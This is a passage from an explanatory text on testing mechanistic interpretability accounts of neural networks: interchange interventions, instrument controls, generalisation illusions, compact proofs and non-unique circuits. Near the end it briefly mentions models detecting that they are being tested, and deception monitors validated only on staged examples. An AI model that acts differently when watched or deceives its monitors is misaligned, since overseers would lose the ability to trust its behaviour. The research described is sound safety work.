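On inputs of 0 and 1, our two statements about the distance network fit equally well, so the choice between them depends entirely on the prior. Someone who prefers the shorter statement will choose "the inputs differ" and be wrong about (3, 1). Barnes also expected realistic hypotheses to be far too long for one person to read, and expected that people would need other methods to help judge them. The post was a proposal and did not report a working system.

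Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains data and answers questions but has no goals of its own. The possible explanations would be readable statements, which the system treats as latent variables, meaning that it never observes whether they are true and has to infer it. It would distinguish "someone wrote that the bridge is safe", which it can observe, from "the bridge is safe", which it can't. Rather than choose one explanation, it would average over them:

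P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, z) · P(z | data)

If each of the two statements about the distance network had a probability of one half, the system would give the answers 1 and 2 equal probability at (3, 1). This is less useful than the right answer but better than confidence in the wrong one, and it shows which experiment to run next.

There are far too many possible explanations to add up, so the plan is to train a network that samples them in proportion to their probability. Researchers had already trained language models to sample chains of reasoning in this way on small problems. The 2025 paper presents the whole system as a research programme. Researchers would also have to ensure that the network uses each statement in its ordinary meaning. Experience with NLAs suggests that readable text doesn't guarantee this.

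### What a short statement omits

People want short statements because they can read them, remember them and notice errors in them. A long description can also hide a failure to explain, because it could simply list the inputs that activate the component. A short statement can be completely accurate. For example, "how far apart the inputs are" correctly describes the distance network for every input, because English happens to have a phrase for what the network computes.

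Without such a phrase, short statements tend to be vague. "Something about the two inputs" is true of every activation in the distance network, so it rules nothing out. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. A score that only penalises false claims will favour such answers, and Bazzani and Mossing's texts became vague even though their reward also counted true claims. It is harder for a vague statement to score well when the score depends on a simulator's predictions, because the statement gives the simulator nothing to predict with.

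Short statements also drop exceptions. A label that is right for 95% of a component's activity may be good enough for a summary of the network. But someone checking whether a model behaves badly in rare circumstances is interested in the other 5%, and the strongly activating texts that are usually collected may contain no example of it. Adding the exceptions makes the statement longer, so whether to include them depends on what the statement is for.

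The hardest omission to detect occurs when a component represents a concept that has no name, a possibility OpenAI raised in 2023. An explainer will usually label such a component with the nearest familiar concept, and the label will look normal and score moderately well. A component that does well in intruder detection but has only poor labels may represent an unnamed concept, since judges can see the pattern but no one has managed to state it.

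Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing words will not be enough to understand AI, and that people should coin new ones for the concepts that models use. A new word would keep statements short, but people would have to learn its meaning by reading through examples, which automatic labelling was supposed to make unnecessary.

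## Testing whether the simplified account holds

Dictionaries, graphs, extracted programs and labels are all hypotheses about a network. The tests that researchers apply to them differ greatly in severity.

| Test | What passing it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outputs on familiar inputs | The account predicts behaviour on inputs of that kind | Other inputs, and the mechanism |
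| Intervene on parts | The parts have the stated effects when changed in the ways tried | Other changes and other inputs |
| Try new kinds of input | The account holds beyond the data used to build it | Kinds of input nobody tried |
| Search for a mismatch | This search found none | What a better search would find |
| Prove a property | The property holds for every input the proof covers | Everything outside the stated property |

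The order is only rough, because even a severe test of outputs gives little evidence about mechanism. The one-neuron network 2 · ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1 + x2 provably matches the distance network on every input. At (3, 1), both output 2, but setting the one-neuron network's neuron to zero changes its output to −2, while setting the distance network's first neuron to zero changes its output to 0.

Large models can also give similar outputs for different reasons. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes", then removed one sentence at a time and measured how much the answer shifted. For the median pair, one model's preferences accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects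 of removing sentences in one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in those effects in the other. Even the 72% overstates the similarity, because two models that both answer correctly will agree for that reason alone. For a Llama model and GPT-4o, the figure for preferences was 66% across all questions, but 42% among questions whose correct answer was "yes" and 35% among those whose correct answer was "no". These models were trained separately, so a network and its own simplification may agree more closely.

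### Swapping activations between inputs

Ablation shows whether a part matters. A swap, or interchange intervention, tests whether the part holds the particular value that the account assigns to it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Write the account as an algorithm with named variables, and state which activations hold each variable.
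2. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Copy the activations for one variable from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the outputs match. A score of 1 over all possible swaps means the algorithm and the network give the same output after every swap. In practice, researchers test a random sample of swaps.

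With (1, 3) as the base and (9, 5) as the source, the distance network's hidden activations are (0, 2) and (4, 0). One account is that the network adds "the excess of x1 over x2" to "the excess of x2 over x1", with one neuron for each. Copying the first neuron's value from the source to the base gives 4 + 2 = 6, as this account predicts. Another account, "the larger number minus the smaller", gives the right output for every input. It predicts that replacing the larger number with the source's 9 gives 9 − 1 = 8. But copying the first neuron gives 6, copying the second gives 0 and copying both gives 4, so neither neuron holds the larger number, nor do the two together.

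Swapped values are more natural than zeros because the network computed them, but they may still form a combination that never occurs in normal running. The state (4, 2), for example, is impossible because the two neurons can't both be on. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this problem in language models. Makelov and others warned in 2023 that a swap can activate normally dormant pathways and so produce an explanation that misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and others replied that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the model.

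A second difficulty is finding where the network stores a variable. Distributed Alignment Search uses gradient descent to look for directions across many neurons that make the swaps succeed. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, also tests what the account leaves out. It replaces each activation with one from another input that the account treats as equivalent, then checks whether the model still performs as well.

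### Controls for the instrument

An intervention can appear to work for reasons unrelated to the simplified account. One safeguard is to test the method on networks whose workings are already known, as Braun and colleagues did with toy networks. Another is to test it where there should be nothing to find, such as on an untrained network. Autoencoders still produce readable features from untrained networks.

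*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) collects failures from one research programme on how language models refuse requests. Each failure produced a believable number instead of an error message. In one, steering a Llama model along a direction for harmfulness had appeared to flip 23% of its replies between complying and refusing. Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the steering on 100 requests and also tested 20 random directions of the same length. The harmfulness direction now flipped no replies, while the 95th percentile for the random directions was 61% of replies flipped at the lower steering strength and 83% at the higher one. A flipped reply was therefore not evidence that the direction had anything to do with harm.

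Another failure concerned a test of whether a direction lies within a small subspace, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the token where an OLMo model decides whether to refuse, moral directions that should have scored highly scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions reached 0.557. A low score at that token therefore couldn't show that a direction was absent from the subspace. The cause was the small number of dimensions in which activations vary there, which Reblitz-Richardson measures with the participation ratio:

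PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here the λᵢ are the variances along perpendicular directions. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, so the activations vary as if they had two dimensions rather than three. At the decision token the ratio was 14.7, although the model has thousands of dimensions. When activations effectively vary in so few dimensions, a random direction typically scores about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 against a three-dimensional subspace.

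Swaps can also fail because the outcome is already near its limit. In the Llama model, swapping activations between harmful and harmless requests changed refusal erratically. The same swaps changed the model's moral judgements consistently, which suggests the method itself worked. The model already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so its refusals could hardly increase.

The result of an intervention also depends on the layer. When Reblitz-Richardson intervened at layer 16, Llama and OLMo seemed to differ greatly in how easily their decisions could be reversed, with a gap of 1.03 on the chosen scale. But Llama's decision was already fixed by that layer. At layer 12, before either model's decision was fixed, the gap was 0.26.

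Simple arithmetic can sometimes expose a fault. The contributions of OLMo's components to one direction added up to 3.05 times the true total because the calculation had skipped a normalisation step. The programme's original check missed the error because it rejected only ratios below 0.90. Including the normalisation brought the ratio to 0.9999.

The evidence for these checks is limited. Each failure appeared in only one or two of the four models, and we can't tell from a list of noticed failures how many went unnoticed. Reblitz-Richardson also reports a serious error in an earlier paper by the same author. Someone found it by rereading the results afresh after publication, not through the checks.

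### Brackets in unfamiliar arrangements

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) give the clearest evidence that a simplified model can pass on familiar inputs and fail on new ones, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. Each model had one attention head per layer and only 32 numbers at each position. The test was to predict the type of a closing bracket that comes at least ten positions after its opening bracket.

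The models seemed to use a method that people had already worked out for transformers. The first layer estimates the nesting depth at each position, and the second attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket at the current depth. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- They projected the keys and queries onto a few directions from a singular value decomposition (SVD).
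- They grouped the keys and the queries with k-means and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made attention one-hot.

The directions and clusters were fitted to 1,000 training sequences, while one-hot attention needed no data. Each simplified model was then tested by how often its predictions matched the original model's.

| Test sequences | Original model's accuracy | Keys and queries cut to 4 dimensions | One-hot attention |
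|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures with new bracket types | 100% | Nearly 100% of predictions match | Close match |
| Unfamiliar structures | Nearly 100% | Considerably worse match | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Considerably worse match | Differs, and is slightly more accurate than the original |

Clustering showed the same pattern as SVD. Someone who tested only familiar structures would have concluded that four of the 32 dimensions contained everything the attention head needed. The familiar sequences were also no longer than 30 tokens, so Friedman and colleagues separately tested unfamiliar sequences of up to 32 tokens. The simplified models made mistakes on these too.

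When the simplified attention made a mistake, it often landed an even number of positions before the correct bracket. One of the strongest signals in the keys and queries was whether the depth was odd or even, and the simplified models kept this signal but lost some finer information about depth. With eight dimensions, the simplified model made errors much like the original's at shallow depths, but failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

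### Understating and overstating what a network can do

SVD keeps the directions in which activations vary most, but these may not be the ones that matter on new inputs. Suppose one coordinate separates odd depths from even ones with a variance of 1, and another gives the exact depth with a variance of 0.01. Keeping only the first coordinate preserves 99% of the variance. In a sequence with depths 1 and 2, that coordinate is enough to identify the depth. In a sequence with depths from 1 to 10, five depths are odd and five are even, so the simplified model fails to match brackets that the original can match.

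Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, and Friedman and colleagues expect it would for some of their clusters. But the simplification can still drop a feature that accounts for little variance, even if the data include it.

One-hot attention errs in the opposite direction because it removes a weakness of the original model. Suppose the correct bracket receives 0.4 of the attention and three brackets of another type receive 0.2 each. The original model copies 0.4 of the correct type and 0.6 of the wrong one, so it may predict the wrong type, while the one-hot model copies only from the correct bracket. This fits the results, since the one-hot model's advantage was largest at great depths and in cases where the original gave the correct bracket the most attention but still failed.

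Someone relying on a simplified model could miss an ability the network has if the model understates generalisation, or trust the network where it fails if the model overstates it. Neuroscientists had a similar problem because they long studied the retina with simple bars and grids, which couldn't reveal that some of its neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

### From brackets to computer code

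Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD test on four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions, and the difference was statistically significant at every number of dimensions they tried. They found no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next.

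The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and Java keywords, which are easier to guess from nearby text. One head, which behaved like an induction head, mattered especially for repeated names. When that head's keys and queries were cut from 64 dimensions to 16, the model's predictions for repeated names matched the original's 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% of the time on an unfamiliar language.

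The effect isn't universal. On a task that translated short instructions into commands, the simplified models did as well as the originals with a verb they had previously seen only by itself, and the gap on longer sequences was small. All of these models were small, and simplifying whole circuits instead of single heads might widen the gaps. At least one comparable case comes from a commercial model. Ameisen and colleagues could explain almost nothing about how Haiku handled a scrambled request using their transcoders, although the transcoders worked on many ordinary prompts.

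### Searching for a mismatch

Someone has to think of new kinds of input before an account can be tested on them. An adversarial search instead uses a program to look for inputs or interventions on which the account fails. Such searches revealed that the email network accepted "25.net", and that some combinations of the components Bushnaq and colleagues' method marks as unimportant can ruin a model's predictions.

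How much we learn from failing to find a mismatch depends on how we searched. Suppose we propose x1 − x2 as a model of the distance network and start searching at (3, 1). The mismatch is exactly zero there and at every nearby point, so a search that follows the gradient would stay where it started and find no error. A search that tried random pairs of numbers would find an error on about half of its attempts. A report of an adversarial result should therefore describe the search, including where it started and how long it ran.

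### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A proof covers every input in its scope, including those that no search would find. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proofs to measure how good an explanation is. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, with attention but no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The aim was to prove a lower bound b on each model's accuracy:

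average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. At the other extreme, we can prove that accuracy is at least zero without doing any work. A good explanation of the model should let us write a short proof that its accuracy is above some high lower bound.

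The models' method was simple. The attention head paid about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copied what it attended to. The order of the numbers hardly mattered. Gross and colleagues turned these facts into 102 proof strategies, including the following:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
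| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention to larger numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row works because softmax attention averages over positions. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs, made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the full input. Checking only these simpler inputs cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and weakens the bound by less than five percentage points.

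Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the proof has to assume that part takes whatever values would harm the model most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Some of the looseness in the bound comes from adding worst cases that can't occur together. For example, if one part contributes y and another contributes −y, with y between 0 and 10, their sum is always zero, but minimising them separately gives 0 − 10 = −10. Moving the shared dependence on y into one term before taking the minimum removes the error. A version of this method accounts for the difference between the table's last two rows.

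More faithful explanations also gave better bounds for proofs of the same length. Several strategies treated the attention scores as a rank-one matrix, and the bounds tended to be higher for models whose scores were close to rank one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. The grade has to include both proof length and the bound, because checking every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation.

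The main obstacle is that small errors compound. The rank-one approximation of the scores was very accurate, but those scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the proof worthless. They suspect there is often no short reason why errors cancel in a real network. If so, worst-case proofs may fail for large models even when the explanation is good. Gross and colleagues suggest arguments about typical errors as a possible alternative. Their models also had no MLPs or normalisation, and they gained no major new insight from the proofs into how the models worked.

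Two works from 2026 aim for a different kind of guarantee in language models. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) puts a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction in place of a layer's activations and defines ε as the average absolute difference in loss between the original and the stand-in. It follows that

average loss of the original ≤ average loss of the stand-in + ε

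A bound on the stand-in therefore gives a bound on the original, which is useful if the stand-in is easier to analyse and ε is small. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) also certifies a model through such a stand-in. These guarantees concern average loss on text from a given distribution, so they would not rule out a complete failure on a rare prompt.

### When several accounts pass

Even an account that passes a strict test may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues checked this by exhaustive search in networks small enough to list every candidate. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. (The distance network also computes XOR when its inputs are 0 or 1.)

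They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. Even a single neuron can have two readings. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2) outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs, so it computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. The other neurons rule out some combinations of readings, but evidently not enough to leave only one per circuit.

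Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms for XOR and found that both could be located in the network with a perfect swapping score, in a total of 159 ways.

Larger networks allowed more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to map algorithms perfectly onto the network rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final small layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

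The problem is probably less severe in real models than these numbers suggest. XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, so an account has few chances to be wrong. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, the number of valid accounts fell as they added functions, up to four. Their test also removes everything outside the circuit at once, a weakness that Bushnaq and colleagues identified in their six-component circuit for "her". Requiring a circuit to keep working when other parts are partly restored would probably eliminate many candidates. Still, Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

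They suggest stricter causal tests that account for every state of the network and justify each omission. They also consider that uniqueness may be unnecessary. For example, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

### Usefulness or full understanding

Several accounts can pass the tests, and whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests with a clear score that stand in for the real goal. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing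 or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but with a time limit and a proxy task to check what they find.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave the example of an Anthropic study in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The study examined whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested, and simple steering of the model's activations had been more effective than complex methods. On this view, a researcher who wants to suppress such awareness needs a direction that works, whether or not many other accounts of the same behaviour would pass a swapping test.

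Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that the field has made plenty of progress towards circuits that are simpler and rigorously faithful, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. A method that works without anyone knowing why can stop working, and it is hard to predict when. Friedman and colleagues' results support this concern, since their simplified models would have passed any proxy task built from familiar brackets.

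But the same results also count against explanations that researchers have tested only on familiar data, however detailed they are. With the pragmatic approach, failure on a task is easy to see, whereas a wrong explanation can look convincing for years. Its weakness is that the result depends on which task researchers choose. A deception monitor that succeeds on staged examples has passed only the mildest test in the table, and researchers can't yet collect many examples of real deception. Full reverse engineering might make up for the missing examples, but the proofs that come closest to it so far cover a one-layer model that picks the largest of four numbers.
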